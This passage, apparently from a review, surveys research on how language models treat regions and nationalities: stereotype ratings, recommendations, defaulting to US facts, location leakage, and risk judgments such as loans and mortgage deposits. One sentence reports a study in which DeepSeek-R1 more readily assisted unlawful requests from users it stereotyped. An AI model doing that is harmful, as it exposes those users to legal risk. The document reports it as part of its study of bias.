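A more informative design gives the less favoured candidate an advantage and increases it until the choice changes. Suppose two models both pick a student from Beijing over an otherwise identical student from Henan, so they get the same score in a forced choice between equals. If one switches once the Henan student has 1 extra point in an exam marked out of 750, its preference hardly matters outside exact ties. If the other switches only at 40 extra points, it would reject many better applicants from Henan.

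Trhlik and colleagues used their models' choices between outcomes to estimate a similar quantity, the exchange rate. An example is how many lives in one region a model treats as equal to one life in another. Putting the same question in a different writing task changed these rates by a median factor of 2.47. A measured 40 points might therefore be 16 or 100 in another setting, so an auditor would need to repeat the measurement in the setting where people will use the model.

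### Knowing a stereotype and endorsing it

A person can know that others call Shanghai's residents cold without believing it. Surveys based on the stereotype content model usually ask only for society's view of a group, but the request for a "default impression" doesn't specify whose view to give. A model could reasonably take it as a question about what people tend to say, its own view, or what is likely to be true.

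*STEREOMAP*, a framework for testing how models rate groups on warmth and competence, avoids part of the ambiguity by asking how society has viewed each group. The models' explanations often cited statistics and research on social disparities, which suggests they were at least partly reporting knowledge. That knowledge could still affect their decisions.

A language model's beliefs are hard to define apart from its behaviour, so it is more useful to test whether the model applies a stereotype without being asked about it. The education and social tasks are therefore better evidence than the ratings. Their prompts say that the candidates are identical in every relevant respect, so a model that consistently favours one region is using information that the prompt has ruled out. But the prompts also rule out every other reason for choosing and still require an answer, so a model might use a stereotype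 there and ignore it when the candidates have real CVs.

An auditor could ask for the same ratings in three ways: first how people in China generally see each region's residents, then how the model itself would describe them, and then which description the evidence supports. A model that gives the stereotype only in answer to the first question is reporting it without endorsing it, at least in words. If its choices between people still follow the stereotype, the stated disagreement has not changed its behaviour.

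Post-training complicates these comparisons because it trains models to be polite. Nicolas and Caliskan (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Stereotype Content in Large Language Models*, asked three models for 50 characteristics of each of 87 social groups, such as races and occupations. The descriptions from the two chatbots, ChatGPT 3.5 and Mixtral, were positive on average, while those from the base model Llama 3 were neutral. Post-training is the most likely cause of this difference, but the models also differ in other ways. A generally favourable tone could hide a stereotype that still affects a model's choices between people.

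In the same study, warmth and competence covered only about 54% of the characteristics that the chatbots listed and 63% of those from Llama 3. Adding topics such as status, beliefs, health, emotions and appearance raised coverage to between 88% and 94%. A model might treat people from a region differently because it associates them with a religion or with illness, and a test of warmth and competence like that of Di and colleagues would miss both associations. Nicolas and Caliskan studied American social groups rather than regions, so the shares for regions could differ.

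### National personas

Another way to find what a model associates with a nationality is to give it a persona, an instruction to play a person from that country. In *From Anger to Joy*, Kamruzzaman, Al Monsur and colleagues (2025) gave four small or older models personas from 110 countries and asked what emotion they would feel in thousands of situations that real people had described. For a big fight with their parents, Gemma 2 named anger when playing an American and sadness when playing a Zambian.

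Across the situations, the models assigned shame more often to people from the Asia-Pacific region, fear and joy to Africans, and embarrassment to Western Europeans. These answers often differed from those of people in the same countries, especially for negative emotions. When asked to explain why a Chinese person would feel shame after arguing with a spouse about a new house, Llama 3.2 cited harmony and "Confucian values". For an American in the same argument, it described only an individual's worry about the relationship.

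*Exploring Changes in Nation Perception with Nationality-Assigned Personas in LLMs* (2024) found that models assigned a nationality generally treated Western European and Asia-Pacific countries favourably and Eastern European ones worst. Some judgments changed with the persona. Personas from Western Europe, Eastern Europe and the Asia-Pacific region were negative about Russia, while those from Africa and Latin America were not. The models had apparently learned something about how views differ between regions, as well as an average reputation for each country.

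*Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) is the most careful test of how much a persona adds. Wang had two small models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, answer 42 questions from the European Social Survey on subjects such as trust, immigration and well-being. The models answered as if they were the survey's actual respondents, with 685 people from each of 30 countries. When Qwen's prompt contained only a person's gender, age and birth year, the typical correlation between the simulated and real national averages was −0.03. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52.

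Adding further details, such as education, income and political views, did not consistently improve the results. The models also could not predict how individuals within a country differed. They seem to associate one expectation with a country's name and apply it to everyone from there. This is close to what people ordinarily mean by a stereotype, even when the expectation matches the country's average. Averaging neighbouring countries' survey results, without a language model, came closer to the real national averages than any version of the simulation.

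Wang also found that the model ranked the countries backwards on some questions where a high number meant a negative answer. This error, which matters for rating audits in general, disappeared when the prompt described both ends of the scale in words. Di and colleagues described every point on their scale, so their ratings are unlikely to have this problem.

Models can also respond differently to questions written in a language than to English questions that mention a speaker of that language. Löhr, Yuan and Färber (2025), in *The Hidden Bias*, gave eight models a political questionnaire, first in English with personas such as "French speaking person", then in the languages concerned. Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers hardly changed with the French-speaking persona, but they moved clearly towards the economic right and towards authority when the questions were in French. GPT-4.1-mini moved the same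 way for Czech in both tests, about twice as far on the economic scale when the questions were in Czech. The Llama models changed little in either test. An audit that only names a nationality in English can therefore underestimate the differences that users in other countries would see.

### Comparison with the predictions about people

The human theory makes two predictions about stereotypes. Di and colleagues' results clearly support the one about status, since the models rated people from richer regions as more capable. The prediction about competition remains untested because the study does not measure which regions compete with each other. The lower warmth ratings for richer regions do not support it, because a region's wealth does not show that it competes with others.

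The nine tasks also don't test the BIAS map's links from warmth to help and from competence to cooperation, because none of them involves aiding someone in need or harming anyone. The closest are choosing who gets an exchange place, which gives a person an opportunity, and choosing a project partner. The table shows GLM-5.2's results for four regions, one for each combination of warmth and competence. Its average ratings across all regions were 3.60 for warmth and 3.70 for competence.

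| Region | Warmth | Competence | Picked for the exchange place | Picked as project partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shandong | 4.33 | 4.00 | 36% | 97% |
| Shanghai | 2.65 | 4.78 | 36% | 97% |
| Tibet | 4.25 | 2.95 | 97% | 6% |
| Henan | 3.21 | 3.58 | 19% | 19% |

Three of the rows fit the theory well. Tibet, rated warm but less competent, gets the opportunity but not the partnership, as the theory predicts for a pitied group. Henan, rated below average on both, gets neither. Shandong does not fit, because a group that seems warm should also receive help.

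These four regions are illustrations, and results from the other models weaken the case. DeepSeek also gave the exchange place to the student from Tibet 97% of the time, but Qwen did so 3% of the time, Claude 12%, Gemini 15% and GPT-5.4 45%. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek may simply have learned that exchange programmes try to widen access for remote regions. GLM-5.2's choices correlate with GDP at −0.35 for the exchange and 0.79 for success at university, so its average for education masks two opposite tendencies.

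Evidence about groups other than regions suggests that "help" needs a careful definition. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts*, found that DeepSeek-R1 more often assisted with unlawful requests when the user belonged to a group it associated with low warmth or low competence. Counting helpful answers would make these users look favoured, even though the help exposed them to legal risk. A proper test for regions would therefore need separate choices about aid, cooperation, exclusion and punishment, each including places from all four combinations of high or low warmth and high or low competence.

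## Experiments on recommendations and advice

Many people ask language models where to go, while few ask them to choose between two strangers from different provinces. Bhagat and colleagues found that 1.7% of requests in ShareGPT, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, were about travel recommendations. People also ask where to study, live or eat, and the answers can affect which places get visitors and money.

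Recommendations and advice can disadvantage a region even when they contain nothing negative about it. The model may leave the region out of its suggestions, or include it but give vague or false advice. The suggestions may also change with the user's region, so two people who ask the same question get different places. Researchers need to measure these effects separately, because a model could recommend Lagos as often as London and still give far vaguer or less accurate advice about restaurants in Lagos.

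### Which places models suggest

Qadri, Davani and colleagues (2025), in *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models*, told a model that they liked one of seven things, including art, museums and spirituality, and asked which city to visit. Of the 280 answers, 49% named a city in Southern Europe, 41% one in Western Europe and 41% one in East Asia. Eight of the world's 22 regions never appeared, including Central, East and West Africa, Central Asia and the Caribbean. The model also mostly named a few cities within each region. London was the only Northern European city it named, and Paris made up 94% of the mentions of Western Europe. South Asian cities appeared often only in answers about spirituality.

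The same bias towards prosperous places appears within one country. In *Unequal Opportunities*, Dudy, Tholeti and colleagues (2025) asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, to recommend American cities and towns for moving, travelling or starting a business. They adapted questions from Reddit, such as one from someone who wanted to open a coffee bookstore in Oregon. *Supplementary material for Unequal Opportunities* (2025) defines a concentration index as the share of all recommendations that go to the five most common places. If 120 of a model's 200 suggestions for Oregon were for the five most common towns, the index would be 0.6.

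Dudy and colleagues found that the recommendations consistently favoured places with certain demographic characteristics, which they say could produce a "rich-get-richer" effect. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) describes the pattern as a preference for popular and high-income places. The effect on local economies is a prediction, since Dudy and colleagues measured what models suggested, not where people then moved or invested. The preference may also be reasonable in some cases, since a prosperous town may be a sensible place to open a shop.

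University recommendations show a similar concentration. *Where Should I Study?* (Shailya, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) tested three small open models (Llama 3.1-8B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B) with requests from 360 imaginary students who differed in nationality, economic class and gender. Each student asked for three master's programmes with a good chance of acceptance. Depending on the model, 52% to 80% of the recommendations were for universities in the United States or the United Kingdom, which have only 19% of the 1,503 universities in the ranking that the study used. Some of the excess is reasonable because many of the highest-ranked universities are there, but the students had asked about their chances rather than prestige. The percentages may not apply to larger models.

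The study also reports that India was invisible to all three models, with a score of zero, which is slightly misleading because Llama named one of the 46 Indian universities on the list. The score combines how many of a country's universities a model names with how well they rank, and a zero for either makes the total zero. The university Llama named scored zero for reputation.

### Missing knowledge and selective attention

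A model may leave a place out because it has no information about it, or because it has the information but recommends somewhere else. More data would help only in the first case. *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities* (Chen, Weng and Moro, 2026) separates the two cases using nearly a million requests for restaurants in 304 neighbourhoods of five American cities. The study used five models, including OpenAI's recent GPT-6 Luna.

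When the models had to rely on memory, 31% of the restaurants they named matched no real one nearby. Invented names were more common in neighbourhoods with fewer visitors and fewer Yelp reviews. They were also slightly more common in richer neighbourhoods when other factors were held constant, so the cause seems to be a lack of text about a neighbourhood rather than poverty. GPT-6 Luna invented 24% of the restaurants it named, compared with 35% for the older GPT-4o-mini.

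The researchers then gave the models a list of 100 real restaurants near each neighbourhood and asked them to pick ten. Invented names almost disappeared. But after 320 requests from different imaginary users, the models had left an average of 41.5% of the restaurants on each list unpicked. Chen and colleagues conclude that the remaining problem comes from how models select restaurants, not from a lack of information about them.

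The 41.5% is not itself evidence of unfairness, because a model that always picked the ten best restaurants would leave out 90%. Fairness depends on how the models choose. The number of Yelp reviews predicted whether a restaurant was ever picked about 14 times as strongly as its average rating did, so the models favoured restaurants with many reviews over those with high ratings. The models also tended to omit the same restaurants. All five left out 18.8% of the restaurants, compared with 2.0% if each model's omissions had been independent, so a user who switches models may not find what the first one missed.

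### How detailed the advice is

Bhagat and colleagues always named the place when they asked for travel advice and stories, so their results show how detailed the answers are rather than which places a model suggests. They sampled up to 25 cities, towns and villages in each of 190 countries. They measured uniqueness by the average rarity of the words in a response, compared with responses about other places. A word such as "dosa" raises the score for India, while "beautiful scenery" would add little to the score for any place.

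Travel advice for sub-Saharan Africa was between 37% and 43% less unique than advice for North America in all five models, and the gap was no smaller in the larger models. A country's fame matters as well as its wealth, since India consistently scored among the highest for uniqueness, along with Italy, Japan and the United States. Stories set in North America contained about twice as many place names as those set in sub-Saharan Africa. Hardship appeared in 20% of GPT-4's North American stories and 47% of its African ones, although about 99% of all stories included some joy.

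Other measures of quality give weaker or opposite results. In travel advice, the number of place names was only loosely correlated with national income (0.12 to 0.42). GPT-4 used a slightly less varied vocabulary for richer countries. Wijewickrema (2026), in *Myth, reality, or in between*, asked ChatGPT about 98 countries and found that its answers were similar in length across regions. Length is a poor test of equal service, however, because an answer about Niger can be as long as one about Italy but contain far less information specific to the country.

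None of these measures shows whether the advice is correct. Bhagat and colleagues tried to check whether the places a model mentioned were near the town in question, but found this too error-prone. GPT-4's responses about poor countries more often included statements that it was unfamiliar with a place or that the place was not known for trips. This is also unequal service, but admitting unfamiliarity is more useful to the user than recommending attractions that don't exist.

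Two older results suggest that advice also gets worse in less populated parts of a rich country. Wijewickrema describes a 2024 study in which ChatGPT had no local information on environmental justice for 83% of the American counties sampled, and those counties tended to be poorer and less densely populated. According to Shailya and colleagues, Campanella and van der Goot (2024) found that models' predictions of salaries, employers and commutes were up to 300% worse for small metropolitan areas than for the largest. These figures are mainly of historical interest because developers have released several generations of models since.

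### Default places

When a request doesn't specify a place, a model tends to give the same few answers, known as defaults. In *Geography According to ChatGPT*, Janowicz, Mai and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier test of 11 models on about 300 types of geographic feature. All 11 consistently named the San Diego Zoo when asked for a zoo, ten named the Everglades for a wetland, and eight mostly named Paris for a city.

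A model's default answer can be sensitive to trivial changes in wording. Janowicz and colleagues sent GPT-5.1 "Name a country, please" 200 times and got Japan 168 times. When they changed the prompt to "Please name a country", Canada became the most common answer, with 104. The older GPT-4.1 gave Brazil in 190 of 200 answers. Such large differences between wordings and versions suggest that defaults don't simply follow how often countries appear in the training text.

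The change is smaller than it looks, however, because the experiment used a temperature of 0.3, which exaggerates small preferences. At that setting GPT-5.1 apparently chose only between Japan and Canada. The ratio of Japan to Canada in its underlying probabilities is then the observed ratio raised to the power 0.3:

(168 ÷ 32)^0.3 = 1.64, or a 62% preference for Japan

(96 ÷ 104)^0.3 = 0.98, or a 49% preference for Japan

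The new wording therefore moved the model's preference by about 13 percentage points, while the share of answers naming Japan fell by 36 points. The change in answers is what matters to users. London is a good answer for one person who likes museums, but if the model gives it by default to a million people, other cities with good museums lose visitors.

### Local and global defaults

Defaults can also make factual answers wrong. "When does the tax year end?" has no correct answer until someone specifies a country, and a model has to guess one from the language or ask. Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, put 44 such questions to 32 models in 12 languages and compared the answers with the facts for 49 combinations of language and country. They measured the global default with

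US bias = share of answers that include the American fact − share expected by chance

The second term is needed because countries sometimes share a fact. The legal drinking age is 21 in both Indonesia and the United States, so a model that answers "21" in Indonesian may be right. In languages other than English, 50% of answers included the American fact, compared with an expected 26%. The bias ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4.

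Most of these answers were less harmful than one might assume from the average. In 17.5% of all responses, the model gave a correct local answer and added the American one unnecessarily. In 6.5%, it gave the American answer instead of the local one, which could mislead someone.

Post-trained models had a stronger US bias than their base versions, although they treated countries that share a language more equally. Mor-Lan and colleagues see the increased bias as a drawback of current post-training. Part of the increase may come from the measure, because an answer that lists several countries counts as American if the United States is one of them, and post-trained models may give longer lists than base models.

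Among countries that share a language, models favoured those with large populations. In Spanish they over-represented Mexico, Spain, Argentina and the United States, and under-represented Honduras, Bolivia and Nicaragua. In French they favoured France over Haiti, Congo and Mali. Guessing the largest country is often the most accurate strategy. If 70% of a language's users live in country A, 20% in B and 10% in C, a model that guesses each country in proportion to its users is right 54% of the time (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²). A model that always answers for A is right 70% of the time, but it is wrong for every user in B and C.

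A model can avoid this trade-off by asking for the location when the rules differ by country, or by stating at the start which country it has assumed, as *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) recommends. Too many such questions would be tiresome, particularly for newcomers who don't yet know the local terms.

Treating a country as a single unit can also hide regional differences. For *Common to Whom?*, Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) asked people from five regions of India about everyday customs, such as what to give new parents. All five regions agreed on only 52 of the 132 questions on which each region had a clear answer. The researchers then gave eight models a choice of regional answers without saying where each came from. The models picked answers from North and Central India 30% to 40% more often than expected, and those from the East and West less often.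 Even when the question named the region, only 13% to 21% of the models' answers were fully correct, though most of the others were partly right. Each region's answers came from five people recruited online, so the survey may also miss much local variation.

### What changes with the user region

Chen and colleagues also varied where their imaginary users came from, describing them as residents of the neighbourhood, people from a neighbouring area, people from another part of the city, or tourists. Models given identical lists of real restaurants chose more expensive and less visited ones for tourists than for residents with the same income.

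Such a difference could be sensible personalisation or a stereotype, so Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same generous budget in every prompt. Of 13 differences between users grouped by income, age, sex or residence, 8 remained significant. They attribute these to expectations about what such people like. That is probably right, but it does not make every remaining difference unfair, since a tourist may well want a more unusual meal than a local resident.

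Asking for local options can also lower the quality of advice. When Shailya and colleagues added a request for "regionally accessible" universities, the average reputation score of Gemma's recommendations fell from 0.59 to 0.30 and that of Llama's from 0.85 to 0.54. Some decline is natural if the best-known universities are far away. The students stated only their nationality, so the models had to guess where they lived.

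The study's accessibility scores cannot show whether the new suggestions were closer. The score is e^(−λ*d*), where *d* is the distance in kilometres between the two countries' capitals and λ is 0.0001 for rich students. No two places on Earth are much more than 20,000 kilometres apart, so the lowest possible score for a rich student is about 0.135, but the reported average for Gemma is 0.125.

### Location leakage

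Unlike requests for restaurant or university advice, the requests Col and Chan tested, such as one for a metaphor about time, have nothing to do with the user's location. They combined each of 193 countries with 100 open-ended requests, for a total of 19,300 prompts, and with 52 creative writing prompts. They put the country in a short user profile before the request, in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), or in both. They counted a response as a leak if it contained the name of the user's country.

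When given no location, Llama 3.1-8B named the country in question in 8 of 19,300 responses (0.04%). When the location appeared in both places, it named the country in 6,121 (31.7%). The table shows the leakage rates for the open-ended requests.

| Model | User profile | System prompt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | Unclear | 21.6% | 31.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.2% | 12.5% | 24.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.1% | 6.7% | 21.5% |
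| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.0% | 3.8% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5-nano | 9.3% | 12.2% | 10.3% |

The paper's count of leaks for Llama with the user profile alone does not match its reported percentage, so that result is unreliable. Col and Chan describe Llama's overall increase as 793-fold, but they calculated this from rounded percentages, and the increase based on the counts is 765-fold. Either multiple depends heavily on the eight leaks in the baseline. The absolute rate is more informative. Almost a third of Llama's responses mentioned a country unrelated to the request.

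The system prompt shown in the paper may have encouraged this, because it also told the model to "avoid being generic" and a local reference is an easy way to comply. But leakage was also common in Claude and Gemini when the country appeared only in the user profile. On the creative writing prompts, where the baselines were below 1%, Qwen's leakage rate reached 21.3% with the location in both places.

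Col and Chan also replaced the country with the word "Unknown". Llama then used that word in up to 2.9% of its responses, about 70 times the baseline, sometimes as if it were a place, as in "the kingdom of Unknown". Col and Chan conclude that a profile affects the output even if it contains no location. The comparison is weak because the baseline counts only country names, while "unknown" is an ordinary word that can appear in a story for other reasons. The test does not show that a profile without a location makes a model mention real places.

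Leakage was highest for Oceania in all five models, and lowest or second lowest for Asia. The largest gap was in Claude with the system prompt, at about 6% for users in Oceania and 3% for those in Asia. The counting method may distort such comparisons because it accepts any word of more than three letters from a country's name, so "islands" counts for a user in Solomon Islands. But a sentence about Bishkek that does not mention Kyrgyzstan would not count, so the true rates are probably higher overall.

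Leakage was not related to a country's GDP per head or internet use. It was slightly lower in countries where more people go to university, but the correlation of −0.20 is too weak to explain much. By contrast, the uniqueness of travel advice and the hardship in stories both varied with national income.

Finally, Col and Chan tried to remove the effect by training Llama and Qwen to give the same neutral response whichever country the profile contained. Llama's leakage went from 13.74% to 13.56% and Qwen's from 12.80% to 12.88%, and neither change was statistically significant. They infer that the bias is built into the pretrained model and that light additional training cannot remove it, but one unsuccessful method is not enough to establish that. They also did not test the simplest remedy, telling the model to use the location only when the request calls for it.

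### When localisation becomes unequal service

The obvious objection is that users want local answers. *MAPLE* (2026) gives examples of questions that a model cannot answer properly without knowing the country, such as which grades count as primary school or which football league is the top division. A model that ignored location would be worse for everyone, especially people outside the United States, whose country it is least likely to guess. Col and Chan accept that using a person's location is often desirable.

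Localisation becomes unequal service when local answers differ in quality, for example if tax advice is less accurate or less specific for a user in Nairobi than for one in Oslo. Low uniqueness in advice about African towns is therefore a warning sign, unlike a difference in content alone.

Localisation can be unwelcome even when it is accurate. The plot of an action film does not need to be set in the user's own country, and a user who keeps getting such plots sees less variety than one whose location the model ignores. One unnecessary mention of Kiribati is trivial. The harm is greater when the location narrows a choice that matters, for example if a student hears only about nearby universities and never learns that the model could have suggested others. A model can reduce this risk by telling users that it has used their location and letting them turn this off. Refusing to help people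 from certain regions would be a more serious form of unequal service.

### Evidence from deployed products

In most of this evidence, researchers either sent requests to a model through a developer interface or ran an open model themselves. A consumer product may add hidden instructions, memories of past conversations, the user's approximate location and web search. Chen and colleagues also set the temperature to 0, so that each prompt had a single fixed answer, while users of an app may see more variety. Their percentages therefore apply to the models under those settings and may not match what someone sees in ChatGPT or Gemini.

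Tests with web search are closer to real use, and they suggest that search does not solve the problem. When Chen and colleagues connected GPT-6 Luna to live search, invented restaurants became significantly less common in only two of the five cities, and the share of real restaurants that it never mentioned rose in three. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports an audit of restaurant advice in Bali from systems by OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Perplexity, all connected to search. In 2,208 runs, they recommended only 689 of 4,776 food venues. A low total is unsurprising because no visitor needs a list of thousands, but it still left 4,087 venues without a single recommendation. For news, *Web search in Latin America* found that language models used less local and less diverse sources than search engines did.

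Location leakage in products remains largely unmeasured. Col and Chan say that companies often insert users' locations into prompts. They imitated common ways of doing this but did not observe any company's hidden prompts. In Claude, the same country name caused four times as much leakage when it was in the user profile as when it was in the system prompt, so the rate in a product could depend heavily on where the company places the location, which outsiders cannot see.

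User reports are a poor substitute for experiments. In Wijewickrema's survey of ChatGPT users, most perceived no geographical bias, though concerns were more common in East Asia and South America. But people normally see only the answers to their own questions, so someone in Lima who gets a short list of restaurants has no way of knowing that a user in Madrid got a better one.

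## Experiments on judgments of risk and trust

Estimates of risk, unlike holiday recommendations, can be checked against outcomes. If a model estimates that 5% of a group of borrowers will default, a bank can later compare that figure with the actual default rate. Countries differ in default rates, crime and how their governments behave, so an estimate that changes with the country may reflect facts, prejudice or both. Swapping the country in an otherwise identical prompt shows that the country changed the answer, but not how much the answer should have changed.

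### When origin should affect an estimate

Suppose a lender has 10,000 applicants from each of two invented countries, and 4% of those from country A and 8% of those from country B will default. If the lender knows only that one applicant is from A and another is from B, an accurate estimate of default risk is four percentage points higher for the one from B. The lender then learns that both have a clean repayment record, as do 80% of people who repay and 10% of people who default.

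| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who repay | 9,600 | 9,200 |
| Of these, with a clean record | 7,680 | 7,360 |
| Applicants who default | 400 | 800 |
| Of these, with a clean record | 40 | 80 |
| Default rate among all with a clean record | 40 ÷ 7,720 = 0.5% | 80 ÷ 7,440 = 1.1% |

The general rule is

odds of default given the record = odds of default before ÷ 8

where the odds are the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment. The record lowers both estimates so much that the justified gap shrinks from four points to about half a point. If a model still gives estimates four points apart, such as 1% and 5%, it puts too much weight on origin. An auditor should check the gap in points as well as the ratio, because the applicant from B remains about twice as likely to default in both cases.

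This calculation assumes that a clean record is equally informative in both countries. If credit agencies in B miss many unpaid loans, a clean record there might be only twice as common among people who repay as among people who don't. An estimate of 4.2% for B would then be justified, and so would a gap of about 3.6 points. An auditor needs to know how good each country's records are before attributing such a gap to prejudice.

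A separate argument is that origin should not count even when it predicts default. Nobody chooses their country of birth, and a careful borrower from B would be penalized for the defaults of strangers. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by national origin. On this view the right gap is zero, so even the accurate half-point gap is unfair. Ignoring origin makes the estimates slightly less accurate. The loss of accuracy is small for applicants with a strong record and larger for those with no record, for whom origin makes a four-point difference.

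Choi and colleagues argue that this moral objection is weaker when a model judges states, because states behave differently from one another and an analyst needs a realistic picture of them. This argument does not apply to a quality such as a nation's honesty, which has no agreed measure.

The same framework applies to travel safety. Crime rates differ between countries, so a country's name is relevant when a user gives no other facts. The silicon gaze audit asked which of two countries is safer and provided no other facts, so its results cannot show whether the model would rely too much on a country's reputation if it also had, say, the crime rate of a particular district.

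### Applicants for loans, homes and visas

When a model has detailed information about a person, openly stated citizenship seems to matter little on average. Chupilkin (2026), in *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, had 18 models from 12 developers give scores from 0 to 100 to applicants for a loan, a job interview and a flat. The loan applicant always earned $50,000 a year, had a credit score of 680 and had made no late payments in five years. Applicants differed only in gender, race, age, education and whether they were citizens of "a Western" or "a non-Western" country. Each model rated all 32 combinations ten times for each kind of application.

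| Application | Average score | Effect of non-Western citizenship | 95% confidence interval | Effect of a degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | 77.3 | −0.61 | −1.27 to 0.06 | +1.54 |
| Job interview | 94.7 | +0.20 | 0.03 to 0.38 | +2.13 |
| Flat | 88.5 | −0.03 | −0.78 to 0.72 | +1.22 |

These small effects are to be expected from the worked example, since the file contains much better evidence than citizenship. But the scores are not probabilities of default, so they can't be used to calculate exactly how large a gap would be justified. The direction of the citizenship effect also varied between models, and averaging partly cancels effects in opposite directions. "Non-Western" also covers countries as different as Singapore and Syria, so a model could treat applicants from the two very differently without changing this average.

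A model may also be more careful when the applicant's description states race and citizenship. *MortarBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that process mortgage applications, used names as a less obvious cue. It added a deposit from a named person or company to a bank statement and asked which deposits, if any, "could be of foreign origin". Seven models flagged 15.7% of deposits from English names and 74.0% of those from non-English names. Gemini, DeepSeek, Kimi and Claude flagged Arabic, Hindi and Mandarin names in all 120 cases.

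A name is some evidence of where money comes from, but a deposit from someone with an English name could also come from abroad, for example from Britain or Canada. Gemini and DeepSeek never flagged one, so a broad reading of "could be" in the question cannot explain their answers. Because of such answers, customers with foreign-sounding names might have to explain more of their deposits. The gap fell from 58.3 to 33.1 percentage points when the same models ran inside a specialised mortgage agent, so the software around a model can reduce the problem.

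Mao and Zhao (2025), in *Digital Gatekeepers*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both since superseded, 10,000 pairs of imaginary immigrants to the United States and asked which immigrant in each pair had the better case for admission. Nine attributes, including country of origin, education and profession, varied at random. This design shows how much each attribute counts when applicants differ in many ways at once, as they usually do in real decisions.

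Employment plans had the largest effect on the choices of both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, as they had for respondents in the survey that Mao and Zhao replicated. GPT-4 almost always rejected applicants who had previously entered the country without permission, while GPT-3.5 was 35% less likely to choose them and the survey respondents were 29% less likely. Some countries of origin had no statistically significant effect. Mao and Zhao still conclude that the models showed stereotypes about nationality and favored privileged groups, so a model can weigh most attributes much as people do and still treat some nationalities unequally.

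### The same sentence about 228 countries

The largest experiment of this kind concerns countries rather than people. In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) wrote sentences with a blank and filled it with the names of countries, politicians or companies. They used 16 models, three languages and four forms of prompt, which gave 1.9 billion data points, including about 177 million on 228 countries and territories.

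Each sentence was meant to contain enough evidence to determine the answer, whichever country it named. For example, if a country's funding claims collapse when its partners ask for verification, the right label is "not credible" for both Sweden and Algeria. The countries appeared in four tasks.

| Task | What the model had to choose | Main pattern across countries |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility | Whether an action is credible | Western industrial states favoured, much of the Global South marked down |
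| Resilience | How urgent a humanitarian situation is, from low to critical | The sharpest contrast between rich and poor countries |
| International law | Whether a violation is an ordinary breach or a serious one | The United States, China, Russia and the United Kingdom marked down, Ukraine and Taiwan favoured |
| Sentiment | Whether a sentence is positive, neutral or negative about the country | Most countries near neutral, with Russia and Myanmar among the exceptions |

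Elbouanani and colleagues gave each label a number, such as 2 for "credible" and 1 for "not credible", and used the model's probabilities to calculate the expected value for each country. They then compared this with the results for the same sentence about every other country:

score = (value for the country − average for all countries) ÷ standard deviation across countries

A country's final score is the average over all sentences. Western industrial countries averaged 0.277 and the Global South −0.053. Sweden had the highest score, at 0.62, and North Korea the lowest, at −1.26. Israel scored 0.149 on average in three tasks but −0.427 in the task on international law.

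Low scores in two of the tasks need careful interpretation. In the task on law, both labels imply that the country broke the law, so a low score means that the model judged the same violation to be more serious. Elbouanani and colleagues suggest that models associate military activity and prominence with non-compliance. In the resilience task, a low score means that the model judged the situation to be more urgent. A relief agency that used such a model might therefore send more help to a poor country, so a low score does not always leave a country worse off.

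Some of the difference in urgency may also be justified, because mass displacement is more dangerous where hospitals are few, and the sentences do not mention hospitals. The models' accuracy supports this reading. On a scale from 0 to 1, it averaged 0.87 for credibility but only 0.45 for resilience, so the resilience sentences often did not determine the answer as intended. The credibility results are therefore better evidence that a country's reputation can outweigh the text in models' judgments.

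### How large the shifts are

The scores do not show how far a model's probabilities moved. Suppose a model's average probability of "credible" across all countries is 90% for one sentence, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and 60% for another, with a standard deviation of 20 points. A country at 92% on the first and 80% on the second scores 1 on both, even though the 2-point shift is trivial and the 20-point shift could change many decisions.

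Because the formula removes these differences in size, a high average score mostly means that a country consistently scored higher than others across sentences. The lean is systematic but may be slight. Accuracy gives some idea of its practical effect. Naming North Korea lowered accuracy by 0.10 overall and by 0.16 in the credibility task, compared with the average country, while most countries stayed close to the average. Countries in the poorest quarter also had significantly lower accuracy. Accuracy is an imperfect check, because a lean towards "credible" adds right answers on some sentences and wrong ones on others.

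The maps for English, Russian and Chinese prompts looked similar. Across countries, politicians and companies, the average size of the scores was 0.203 in English, 0.088 in Russian and 0.085 in Chinese. China scored worse in Chinese than in English, and Russia scored worse in Russian. Elbouanani and colleagues infer that the models carry over associations from mostly English training text. However, the Russian and Chinese prompts were all translated from English, and prompts written by people in Moscow or Beijing might elicit different associations.

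They also checked their invented sentences against real text, and the two sets of scores correlated at between 0.57 and 0.98. The check covered politicians, parties, companies and news sources, but not countries. The 16 models, all with openly available weights, date from December 2023 to April 2025, so the results may not hold for the models people use today.

### Disputed events

Judging who was right in a historical dispute is harder still, because there is often no accepted answer. In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) collected 109 events, each involving two of four powers: the United States, the United Kingdom, China and the Soviet Union. For each event, they gave a model a neutral description and one account from each side. In the American account of the Greek Civil War, the United States helped defend Greek democracy, while in the Soviet account,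 a popular movement faced foreign interference. The model could choose either account, call both equally correct or call both wrong.

They first presented the accounts without labels, then labelled each with its country, and finally swapped the labels. The table shows the results for disputes between the United States and China.

| Model | No labels: American / Chinese account | Correct labels: American / Chinese account | Swapped labels: both wrong |
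|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 81% / 19% | 71% / 21% | 43% |
| GigaChat-Max | 71% / 14% | 14% / 24% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 31% / 21% | 24% / 14% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 29% / 24% | 38% / 14% | 76% |

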